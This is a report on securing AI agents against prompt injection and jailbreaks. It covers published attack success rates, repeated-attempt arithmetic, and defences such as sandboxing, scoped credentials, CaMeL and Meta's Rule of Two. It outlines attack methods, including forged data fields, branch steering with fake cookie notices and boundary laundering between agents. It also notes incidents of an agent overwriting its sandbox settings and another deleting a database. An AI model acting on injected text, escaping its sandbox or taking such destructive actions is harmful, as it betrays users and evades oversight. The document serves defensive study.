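Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against injections and jailbreaks in this way. Three of the defences used special prompts, three used training, four were filters, and two relied on a hidden check that attackers were not supposed to know about. The researchers picked the attack they expected to work best against each one, from four families:

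- **Gradient methods** use a model's internal calculations to work out which changes of wording would help the attack.
- **Reinforcement learning** trains a language model to write better attacks from the scores its earlier ones received.
- **Search** keeps the most promising attacks and has a language model produce variations on them.
- **Human attackers** took part in an online competition with more than 500 participants.

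Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. In a selected subset of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one human participant succeeded in every case.

The researchers assumed that attackers knew how each defence worked and had plenty of computing power, but did not study how much an attack would cost. They tested each defence on the benchmark its designers had used, so the results don't show which defence is best. The paper predates the models of 2026, and a current model with a similar filter might do better. But the original near-zero figures were poor evidence of resistance to a determined attacker. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worth having because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

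Persistence also changes which models look safest. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes a Cisco comparison of single prompts with longer conversations in which the attacker could respond to a refusal. The attack success rate against Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% to 73%. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did better in the longer test, where its rate of about 8% was the lowest of the 15 models. These attacks came from the person talking to the model, so the figures don't apply to injections in emails or web pages.

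### Attack success rates in 2026

In late 2025, Gray Swan ran a public competition with British and American government institutes and several AI developers. Dziemian and colleagues report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. Participants could see the conversation up to the point of attack and knew which action they had to trigger. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent also hid the attack from its user. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

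Even for a single model, the attack success rate varies between tests. When the organisers replayed 2,679 attacks that had each beaten at least one model, 2.5% succeeded against Opus 4.5, five times its rate in the competition. In another Gray Swan test, which VentureBeat says used coding tasks, one "very strong" attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The competition's total includes many failed experiments by people of mixed ability, whereas the other two tests started with attacks that were expected to work.

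Newer figures come from outside tests and from system cards, the reports Anthropic publishes with its models. In December 2026 Gray Swan launched a public tracker, which it says it funds independently of the developers. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives some of the tracker's results, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds one for Moonshot's Kimi. *INFUSE* (2026), an academic benchmark, tests both older and newer models. Rows from different tests cannot be ranked against each other.

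| Test and setting | Model | Attempts | Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's tracker, indirect injection | Gemini 4 Argon | Within 15 | Not reported | 2.3% |
| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Within 15 | Not reported | 2.5% |
| | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Not reported | Not reported | 64.7% |
| | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Within 15 | Not reported | 94.3% |
| Gray Swan's benchmark in Anthropic's July card: coding, tools and screen control | Claude Opus 5 | 1 | None reported | 0.2% |
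| | Claude Opus 5 | Within 15 | None reported | 2.0% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Within 15 | None reported | 20.0% |
| Anthropic's browser test, 129 scenarios | Claude Opus 5 | Not reported | None | 3.7% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | Not reported | Auto mode | 0% |
| Coding, against an adaptive automated attacker (VentureBeat) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | None | 7.03% |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | Anthropic's | 2.09% |
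| Graphical interface (VentureBeat) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | None | 17.8% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Within 200 | None | 78.6% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Within 200 | Anthropic's | 57.1% |
| INFUSE, simulated agent tasks | Average of older and newer models | 1 run | None | 19.6% or 15.4% |

Gemini 4 Argon's 2.3% and Opus 5's 2.0% may not be directly comparable. Both come from Gray Swan and allow 15 attempts, but the tests took place months apart and may not have used the same attacks. Comparisons within the tracker are more reliable, and the gap between 2.3% and 94.3% is too large to be noise. Nemotron and Kimi are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, often without the filters a large developer puts around its own product.

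The two INFUSE figures come from scoring the same kind of runs in two ways. A language model judged 19.6% of the attacked runs compromised, and a rule-based check found 15.4%. Scenarios matter at least as much as scoring. In August, *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Simon Segal, 2026) tested eight leading models in 147 workplace scenarios, and each model failed in most of them. Cohen and Simon Segal published the result for Alice, a company that sells AI security services. Their result is hard to reconcile with a rate of 2% unless the attacks or the definition of failure were very different.

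### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attacker can usually send another email. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. When the attempts are independent, all *n* fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 10% over ten attempts and 63% over 100. Reducing *p* to 0.1% lowers the chance over 100 attempts to about 10%, but an attacker who can make 1,000 attempts still has a 63% chance. Each tenfold reduction in *p* means the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success.

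Real attempts are not independent, as a comparison with Anthropic's published rates shows.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan's benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan's benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 4.5, "very strong" attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, "very strong" attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |
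| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

The measured rate is lower every time, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose an attack always succeeds in one of 100 scenarios and never in the other 99. The average success rate is 1% per attempt, and after 100 attempts at each scenario, the attack has still succeeded in only 1% of them. Whenever scenarios differ in difficulty, averaging over them gives a lower figure than putting the average *p* into the formula.

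Other effects push the rate up. An attacker who sees a refusal can reword the next attempt, so *p* may rise with practice. Successful attacks can also be reused. Dziemian and colleagues found one template that, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, so an attacker can develop attacks on a resistant model and then use them on weaker ones. Across the whole competition, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas.

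Defenders can learn too. A company that notices the first five attempts can block the sender before the sixth, which the formula ignores.

Whether attempts are independent matters little to an attacker who doesn't care which victims are compromised, because the expected number of successes is the number of attempts times the average *p* either way. If *p* averages 0.2%, an injection sent to 10,000 assistants would succeed about 20 times. A real campaign might succeed less often, since the attacker wouldn't see each victim's conversation as the competitors did.

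### Whether injection can be solved

OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits*, Michael Bargury of Zenity calls training and statistical filters "an imaginary boundary" and argues for technical restrictions that make certain actions impossible.

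Attack success rates have nevertheless fallen between models compared on the same test. The rate of success within 15 attempts dropped from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed their collected attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. Changes of this size matter more than Bargury's phrase implies, because they force an attacker to make more attempts and give defenders more chances to notice them.

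Progress is uneven. OpenAI's score on Gray Swan's benchmark barely changed between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On the same benchmark, attackers succeeded against Anthropic's Mythos 5 within 15 attempts only 2.6% of the time, according to figures that Schneier on Security quotes. But Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concludes from the system card that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections. Both can be true, because a system card covers several settings and a model can improve in one while getting worse in another.

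Even a score of zero would not prove that attacks never work. If attacks on Opus 5 in auto mode succeeded in 2.3% of browser scenarios, a random sample of 129 scenarios would show no successes about one time in 20. Nasr and colleagues argue more generally that a test can show that a defence is broken but can never prove that it is sound. Falling attack success rates would therefore not refute OpenAI's statement, which is about a guarantee rather than how often attacks succeed.

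The most informative evidence would come from skilled people who attack complete products over a long period and have a reason to report what they find. Gray Swan has repeated its competition several times in 2026, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week bug bounty, sponsored by several laboratories, for indirect injections in working agents. Low attack success rates in these tests would be stronger evidence of resistance than low rates on an old list of attacks.

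The acceptable attack success rate depends on what a successful attack is worth. A small firm might accept 0.2% for an assistant that only drafts replies for the firm's owner to check. If the assistant can pay invoices, a thief may think it worthwhile to try thousands of times, and the firm should plan for one attempt to succeed.

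## Limiting what an agent can reach and do

A firm whose agent pays invoices needs limits that still hold after a prompt injection has succeeded. A deterministic control is a limit that ordinary software enforces regardless of the model's output. For example, a payment service can reject all transfers to unknown accounts, whether the call came from an attacker's instruction, a mistake or an action the agent took without instruction. The Frontier Model Forum recommends placing such limits outside the agent's reasoning, where nothing in its context can override them. However, a limit that stops harmful actions usually stops some useful ones too.

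The strictest limit is not to use an agent at all. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies suggest that organisations consider reducing or dropping low-value repetitive work before giving it to an agent.

### Files and networks

Coding agents run commands with their user's permissions, as NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains. Without a sandbox, an injected command can read or change whatever the user can. A sandbox might let commands write to one project folder, use the programming tools they need and see nothing else on the machine. With such a sandbox, the agent could not have read PocketOS's forgotten token if the file containing it was outside the project folder.

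Network limits determine whether data can leave. In interim advice on agents published in August 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends blocking all connections by default where possible, then allowing those the task requires (summarised in Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). The list of exceptions needs care, because EchoLeak and ForcedLeak both got data out through approved domains. An agent that may download code from GitHub may also be able to post secrets there, unless a proxy between the two can block uploads while allowing downloads.

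Sandboxes vary in strength. According to DIGIT, the NCSC describes levels of isolation ranging from an agent that runs alongside other programs with no barrier to one on its own hardware. The NCSC also warns that an agent may find a flaw in the sandbox and escape. Auto-GPT's sandbox failed in a simpler way, because the agent could overwrite the sandbox's settings.

A sandbox does nothing about harm done through permitted actions, such as an email assistant sending out a stolen contract.

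### Credentials and checks on individual calls

Credentials control what an agent can do on other organisations' systems. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by the identity specialists Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, criticises the long-lived API keys that developers often give their agents. An API key is a string that a program sends to a service in place of a password. The key often gives access to everything the service offers, and anyone with a copy can use it. People leave copies in settings files and logs.

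If a token expires after 15 minutes, a thief who finds it in last week's log can't use it. Services can also tie a token to a secret that stays on the agent's machine, so a copy does not work elsewhere. If PocketOS's token had covered only web domains, an agent could not have used it to delete a storage volume.

None of this stops an attacker who steers the agent while its token is valid and wants something the token allows. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions it is authorized to take there. Other software therefore has to check whether each call is authorized.

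*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a harness built on this idea. The model only proposes actions. The program that hosts the agent checks each proposal against its permission rules, then runs it, refuses it or asks the user, and keeps a record. The paper claims no formal guarantee of safety, because safety depends on the rules and on how securely developers have written the tools.

Good rules can be very simple. A refund tool that rejects any refund larger than the original payment would have stopped the $4,800 refund, without having to determine why the model got it wrong. Rules for a shell are much harder to write because one command can do almost anything. Rules for email are difficult because the user may have asked for a message to an unfamiliar address, or an attacker may have supplied the address, and the call looks the same in both cases. To tell them apart, the software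 has to know where the address came from.

### CaMeL and a document for Bob

CaMeL, which researchers from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, keeps track of this. It builds on Willison's dual LLM pattern, in which a privileged model plans the tool calls without ever reading untrusted text. A separate quarantined model reads that text and cannot call tools.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes the researchers' example of a user who asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The user says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes.

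1. The privileged model receives the request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the notes. It writes a program in a restricted version of the Python programming language. In simplified form, the program looks like this:

```
notes    = find_meeting_notes()
name     = ask_quarantined_model("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address  = ask_quarantined_model("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
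document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

2. The plan is now fixed. An interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out code step by step, starts to run it. The privileged model does not see what the tools return, so nothing in the notes can add a step.
3. The interpreter passes the notes to the quarantined model, which picks out the document's name and Bob's address. An injection in the notes may fool this model, but the model can only return a wrong answer.
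4. The interpreter attaches tags to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it. Since `address` came from `notes`, it inherits the tags of the notes.
5. Before it sends the email, the interpreter checks a policy, such as a rule that the recipient must be an address the user already trusts. If an attacker has replaced Bob's address in the notes, the new address fails the check, and the interpreter blocks the call or asks the user.

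The tags are called capabilities, after the older idea that Hardy used to repair his compiler, and they give CaMeL its name (CApabilities for MachinE Learning). They record whose text influenced a tool call, information that an ordinary tool call lacks. The dual LLM pattern had no such check, so the attacker's address would have gone straight into the email. Willison learned about this flaw from the CaMeL paper.

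The outcome depends on what the attacker writes in the notes:

| Text planted in the notes | Result |
|---|---|
| An order to forward the whole mailbox | Nothing happens, because the plan has no such step |
| The attacker's address in place of Bob's | The policy stops the email or asks the user |
| The name of a different document | Bob receives the wrong document, unless the policy also checks whether he may read it |
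| A false account of the meeting | No effect on this request, but a later summary of the notes would repeat it |

The third row matters most if Bob is the attacker. He could edit the shared notes to request the salary list, and a policy that checks only whether the recipient is trusted would allow it. CaMeL enforces whatever policies it is given, so someone has to write good ones and keep them up to date. Willison considers this a serious weakness because he still finds such rules hard to get right after two decades of work on application security.

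### How much work CaMeL prevents

The latest version of the CaMeL paper reports that the system completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Later tests produced much lower completion rates. *SecureClaw* (2026) introduces a rival system of the same name and compares it with CaMeL. None of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59.

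*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested defences on newly generated attacks. Without a defence, 17.5% of attacks succeeded. CaMeL cut that to 2.5% but completed only 27.5% of the tasks. PromptArmor, a filter that uses a language model to find and remove injections, let 7.5% of attacks succeed and completed 90% of the tasks. The test was probably small, since every figure is a multiple of 2.5%, as it would be with 40 cases. If there were 40, PromptArmor let through only two more attacks than CaMeL.

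Part of the gap between 77% and 30% may come from how the testers set up CaMeL. Its planner writes code to handle a tool's output before it receives any output, so it must be given the format. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, had to add the output format to every tool description, as the original researchers had done, before CaMeL performed reasonably. A company that connects a badly documented third-party MCP server would have the same problem.

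Unlike the SecureClaw team, Peters-Gill and colleagues have an interest in CaMeL doing well, because one of them, Ilia Shumailov, also worked on it. They still found that CaMeL lowered the completion rate on AssetOpsBench, a test in which several agents work together on professional tasks, by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest models, the average loss was 13.4 points.

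CaMeL also seems to add less protection to stronger models, at least against known attacks. In a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents, none of 949 attacks worked on GPT-5.5 without CaMeL, while 36.1% worked on the older GPT-4.1. In these tests, CaMeL made the GPT-5.5 agent less useful and no safer, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might have succeeded. A fixed benchmark also cannot measure CaMeL's main advantage, which is protection against injections that nobody has written yet.

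Some tasks do not suit a fixed plan. Debugging software, for example, often requires reading an error message before deciding what to try next, and a planner that never sees the message cannot do that. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper by 11 researchers who openly accept this limitation and deliberately design agents that cannot solve arbitrary tasks. In the simplest design, the agent picks an action from a fixed menu and never reads the result.

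### Attacks that CaMeL does not stop

CaMeL's designers do not claim to have solved prompt injection. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) notes that they acknowledge remaining side channels, which leak information through a program's behaviour instead of its output. For example, if a program fetches a page from an outside site once for each unpaid invoice, whoever runs the site can count the requests to learn how many invoices are unpaid.

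An attacker can also forge data without giving any instruction. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that imitate the punctuation between fields, using text in a field that outsiders control. For example, the body of an attacker's message might contain what looks like the start of a new message from the user's manager, so the model attributes the attacker's words to the manager. Of 108 such attacks, 23.1% succeeded against CaMeL in its normal mode.

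None succeeded in CaMeL's strict mode, which also tracks implicit flows, where a value affects what a program does without being copied anywhere. Suppose a program sends one of two prepared messages depending on whether a forged field contains the manager's name. Neither message includes text from the field, but the field determines which one the program sends, so strict mode treats the message as dependent on the field. Because strict mode counts more values as untrusted, the policy is likely to interrupt more legitimate work.

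In branch steering, the attacker picks between steps already in the plan. A plan for a computer-use agent might include a step for closing cookie notices, since many websites show them. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied CaMeL's approach to such agents and attacked them with an advertisement that imitated a cookie notice. Checking the page's code exposed some of these fake notices, but others were disguised in the code too. Another attack got past even the strongest check, in which two models examined the page and the screenshot. The basic design used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, and the strongest check raised this to 6.57 times.

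CaMeL's protection can also fail when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three agents, each running CaMeL without data policies. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack.

1. A database agent fetched the applicants' records, which contained an injected instruction to email them to an outside address. Its plan did not change.
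2. The lead agent had a summary made, also without changing its plan. It then wrote a request to a notification agent and put the summary inside it.
3. The notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user. Its privileged model read the injection as an instruction and planned an extra email, which sent the data out.

Every agent had followed its own rules, but the text lost its untrusted status when it passed from one agent to another. The researchers call this boundary laundering. They also prove that if agents can pass on what they read, some request will eventually put untrusted text into another agent's instructions.

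Their repair gives each request two fields, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter rejects any request whose instructions contain tool output, and the receiving agent's planner cannot see the data. In their adapted AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0% with the two fields. The repair lowered the completion rate on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 points.

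### The Rule of Two and a logged-in browser

CaMeL requires a new kind of harness. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a rule that designers can apply to an existing one. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
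- **C:** it can change things or communicate externally.

The rule adapts the lethal trifecta by expanding the third property to include making changes, so it covers sabotage as well as theft. An agent that needs all three properties should run only with a person's approval or some other reliable check.

A browsing agent that is logged in to its user's airline account to find and book a cheap flight has all three properties. It reads pages written by strangers, can see saved passport and card details, and submits forms. The designer can remove any one of these properties, but each removal has a drawback.

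| Property removed | How | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent opens only the airline's own pages, and none that show other customers' text | Price comparison with other sites |
| B | The browser starts logged out, with no saved sessions | Booking through the account |
| C | A person confirms every booking, and the agent cannot open web addresses it has composed itself | The chance to leave the agent unattended |

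Meta chooses the last option for its example of a travel assistant. Confirming payments would not be enough by itself, because an injection could still leak the passport number through a web address.

The user could also split the job between two sessions. A logged-out agent compares prices, then a new session with an empty context logs in and books. Only the flight number, date and price should pass between them, since a written summary could carry an injection into the second session. The drawback is that the agent can no longer change the plan partway through, for example by looking for another airline when the fare has gone up.

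Meta says that the rule "deterministically" reduces the severity of the risks. That is true only when the removed property is completely gone. A logged-out browser, for example, has no account to misuse, but a person who confirms bookings may not read them, as Meta concedes. Meta also accepts that the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes. Replit's agent, for instance, could have deleted the database without reading anything written by an outsider. Meta accepts too that some popular uses will not fit the rule, such as background jobs where asking a person would be disruptive.

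### Who acted, and on whose behalf

Suppose an accounting firm runs three agents through one shared service account, a login that belongs to software instead of a person. The log shows that this account deleted 400 invoices overnight, but the firm cannot tell which agent did it or which employee assigned the task. It also cannot withdraw one agent's access without stopping the other two.

Letting each agent use its owner's personal login creates a different problem, because the log then shows that the owner deleted the invoices when the agent did. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. The log could then show that the invoice agent deleted the invoices while working for a particular employee.

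Authority should also shrink each time someone passes work on. If an agent receives the permissions *P* and gives a sub-agent a job that needs the permissions *N*, the sub-agent should get only those in both sets:

*P* ∩ *N*

At the accounting firm, the chain might look like this:

| Who | Permissions |
|---|---|
| Ana, an employee | Read all financial records; pay up to £10,000 |
| Her invoice agent | Read October's invoices; pay one supplier up to £2,000 |
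| A sub-agent that extracts the amounts | Read October's invoices for ten minutes |

An injection hidden in an invoice first reaches the sub-agent, which cannot make payments. The supplier could still submit an inflated bill for £1,900, and the invoice agent could pay it. Restricting the agent's authority limits the loss but does not verify that the payment was correct.

Much of the technology for limiting an agent's access already exists. OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing a password. Its traditional permissions are broad, such as permission to make payments, but an extension called Rich Authorization Requests can express more specific ones. NIST mentions work on transaction tokens, which would carry details of the original authorisation from one agent to the next and help narrow that authorisation along the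 way.

It is harder to decide what a job needs. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, ask how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions at the time of deployment. Their February 2026 concept paper, from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), proposes a project to test existing identity standards on agents. It has five areas of interest:

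- distinguishing agents from people in systems that manage access
- granting agents permissions and enforcing them
- linking each agent to the user who delegated authority to it
- logging what each agent does and making the log visible
- tracking where prompts and data came from, so that policies can take this into account

The last item resembles CaMeL's tags, applied to a whole organisation. The project would produce a practical guide with worked examples, not binding rules. At first it would cover only agents inside organisations, not external agents from untrusted sources. That excludes a difficult case, in which a shop has to tell whether a visitor to its website is a customer or an agent using the customer's password.

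The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). By November 2026, the NCCoE had published a summary of the comments and was collecting more to help it decide what the project should cover (*Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*).

### When to ask a person

CaMeL, the Rule of Two and most permission systems ask for human approval when the software cannot decide whether to allow an action. This works only if the person reads the request and can judge it. NIST compares the risk of careless approval to an attack on logins in which a thief who has a password repeatedly triggers confirmation requests until the tired victim accepts one. An agent can wear its user down in the same way without any malicious intent, because nearly every request is legitimate and clicking "allow" lets the work continue.

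In the Anthropic test, which is the best available measurement, few of the paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that new users of Claude Code chose to let it run without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some of them had probably stopped approving each step and begun supervising the work more generally. Neither study measured how a person's refusal rate changes as the number of prompts rises. NIST's warning about fatigue is plausible, but it relies on the comparison with logins.

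The obvious remedy is to ask users for approval less often. The Frontier Model Forum suggests asking for confirmation before high-stakes or irreversible actions. For most office agents, these would include paying a new recipient, deleting records without a backup, publishing something and changing the agent's own permissions. Based on Anthropic's sample of tool calls, an agent that asked only about irreversible actions would interrupt its user about eight times in 1,000 calls. Reading a file inside a sandbox needs no approval, and Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had reduced Claude Code's permission prompts by 84% in internal use.

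MCP has a feature called elicitation, which lets a server ask the user for more information during a task. A malicious server could use it to ask for a password. The protocol's documentation warns against using elicitation for sensitive information, and a harness can enforce that warning by refusing to show forms that ask for such information.

The approval dialogs that remain have to show what the agent will do. Cursor's dialog hid the argument that contained the stolen key, so even a careful user would have approved the call. A good request to pay an invoice would show the recipient, the amount, where the account number came from, and a warning that the firm had never paid that account before. NIST also describes work on "flight plans", in which a person approves a set of actions in advance instead of one at a time. This suits CaMeL, which produces its plan before the agent reads anything.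 But the plan for Bob's document contains a variable where the address will go, so a user who approves the plan has not approved the recipient.

Making an action reversible can work better than asking the user to approve it. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions gives customers time to notice a mistake without interrupting anyone beforehand. An email can't be taken back once it has reached a stranger, so it makes more sense to ask the user before sending one.

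## Who does the work, and how the field is organised

In September 2022, people discussed prompt injection mainly on Twitter and Willison's blog. By late 2026, academics, standards bodies, intelligence agencies and large security companies were all working on agent security, and they used similar names for it. OWASP has an Agentic Security Initiative, the Frontier Model Forum writes about "agentic security", and NIST has asked the public about "AI agent security".

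Job titles are often broader than agent security. When OWASP (2025) announced its agentic Top 10, it introduced two of the list's leaders as a senior manager of AI security at Tenable and the head of AI security at Kainos. Two people are a small sample, but their titles suggest that some employers treat agent security as part of a wider job.

### Research venues and competitions

Greshake and colleagues presented their paper on indirect injection in November 2023 at AISec, a workshop held alongside a large computer security conference. AgentDojo appeared the following year at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. By October 2025, Kim and colleagues had selected 128 papers and web documents for their survey, all published since 2023. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists the survey as accepted for that year's USENIX Security, a leading security conference.

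Funders and researchers have also started to write agendas for the field. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, published a map of open problems in agent security in 2025. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for AI security as a whole, cites that map.

Competitions let researchers collect attacks from far more people than a laboratory employs. Over the winter of 2024–25, Microsoft and academic partners ran LLMail-Inject, in which participants sent emails to a simulated assistant and tried to make it send a message of their choosing. The organisers had protected the assistant with several published defences, so participants had to adapt their attacks. The 839 participants made 208,095 different submissions.

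Gray Swan ran a larger contest in spring 2025. The resulting NeurIPS paper, which *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) cites, reports about 1.8 million attempted attacks on 22 models. More than 60,000, or roughly 3%, succeeded. OWASP also offers a permanent practice target called FinBot, a deliberately vulnerable financial application.

### Bug bounties and vulnerability records

A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws. OpenAI started one in April 2023, but at first excluded jailbreaks and other problems with what a model said. In October 2025 Google opened a separate bounty for its AI products. It pays the most, up to $20,000 before bonuses, for "rogue actions". An injection that makes an assistant unlock a door would count, but a complaint about the content of a model's answer would not. This rule rewards researchers for showing what an agent can be made to do, which is closer to what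 its users need to know.

Public records of flaws are less consistent. Microsoft gave EchoLeak an entry in the CVE list, but Digital Matters found none for Plugin4Shell. An entry usually identifies a flaw in particular versions of a product. That suits the missing check in Plugin4Shell better than it suits a prompt injection, which may work in 3% of attempts against a hosted model that its developer can change without notice. Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network were among those who asked NIST for a similar database designed for AI, according to *Securing AI Agent Systems*, the Technology Policy Institute's digest of replies to the agency.

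### The bodies that write guidance

OWASP spent more than a year on its agentic list. Its review board included members from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. The list is voluntary, but it has influence because security companies such as Palo Alto Networks and Cycode have written customer guides around its ten headings.

Many of the people behind OWASP's list work for companies that sell security products, including Tenable and Exabeam. The founder of OWASP's earlier list for language models is Exabeam's chief product officer. OWASP published 19 endorsements with its announcement, and only one came from someone at a government body. HUMAN Security used its endorsement to promote AgenticTrust, a product for governing agents. These people know the attacks well, but they also benefit when customers worry about those attacks. OWASP's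 Agentic Security Initiative publishes a quarterly guide to open-source and commercial tools, so the same project describes the risks and directs readers to products.

In Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), the developers' association welcomed NIST's plan for voluntary guidelines. Its June brief, which it calls a preliminary overview, divides responsibility for an agent's security among several groups:

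- developers, who train the model and assess its likely uses
- deployers, who set up the sandbox, permissions and monitoring
- providers of tools and harnesses
- third parties that deal with agents, such as online shops
- users, who decide what an agent may access

The Forum notes that the potential damage grows with the permissions a user grants, but users can only manage permissions they understand. Crane did not know that PocketOS's token could delete storage volumes, and only Railway could have changed that. When developers decide how to divide responsibility, what they leave to everyone else also needs scrutiny.

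Two other bodies bring companies together. The Coalition for Secure AI started in July 2024 under OASIS Open, a standards organisation, and has a working group on secure designs for agents. The Agentic AI Foundation governs MCP and the AGENTS.md format. Its working groups include outsiders such as the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, according to the institute's *NIST RFI Response*.

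Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each belong to the Forum, the Coalition and the Foundation. If all three groups recommend the same measure, that may reflect agreement among these five companies more than three separate assessments.

The Foundation has the most direct influence on software, because developers have to follow MCP if they want their products to work with it. But the Forum points out that the security of MCP's access controls depends on how carefully people implement them.

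Older standards organisations are also adapting. The OpenID Foundation, which has maintained standards for logging in to websites for nearly two decades, now has a community group on AI identity. The group's threat-modelling team wrote the foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026). *AI Identity* (2026) cites a first draft of an internet specification for authenticating agents. Anyone can submit such a draft, and it has no official standing unless a standards group adopts it.

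### NIST asks what to do

NIST's work on agents involves a small centre that began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the Department of Commerce said its brief included resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), to match the federal government's new term for AI.

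On 8 January 2026, while it was still CAISI, the centre published NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). The announcement, NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, focused on risks that arise when software acts on a model's output, and set aside ordinary software flaws such as faulty login checks. The risks included hostile data, models that someone has tampered with, and harmful actions with no attacker involved, such as specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the wording of a goal in a way its designer did not want.

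Cybersecurity Dive reports that more than 930 organisations and individuals had replied by the March deadline. The Technology Policy Institute counted just over 80 substantive comments. If both counts are right, fewer than one reply in ten was substantive, so the total reflects attention to the subject more than expertise in it.

In May, NIST published *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). Respondents widely agreed that agents face new threats and that worries about security discourage adoption. Most also thought that established security practices still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to promote standards, help organisations share information and explain how to implement protections.

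The most common request in the Institute's digest was for NIST to extend its existing frameworks instead of creating a new one. Amazon, Microsoft and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology took this position. There was also broad support for at least one deterministic control outside the model. Perplexity, which sells a browsing agent, supported this in a reply that it then republished as a research paper, *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The paper draws on experience with millions of users, which few academics could match, but it is also Perplexity's submission to the body that may write standards for its product.

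Other companies' proposals often resembled what they sell:

| Company | What it sells | What it proposed to NIST |
|---|---|---|
| Okta | Software for managing logins | Treat agents as "first-class digital identities" |
| GoDaddy | Web domains | A naming service for agents based on web domains |
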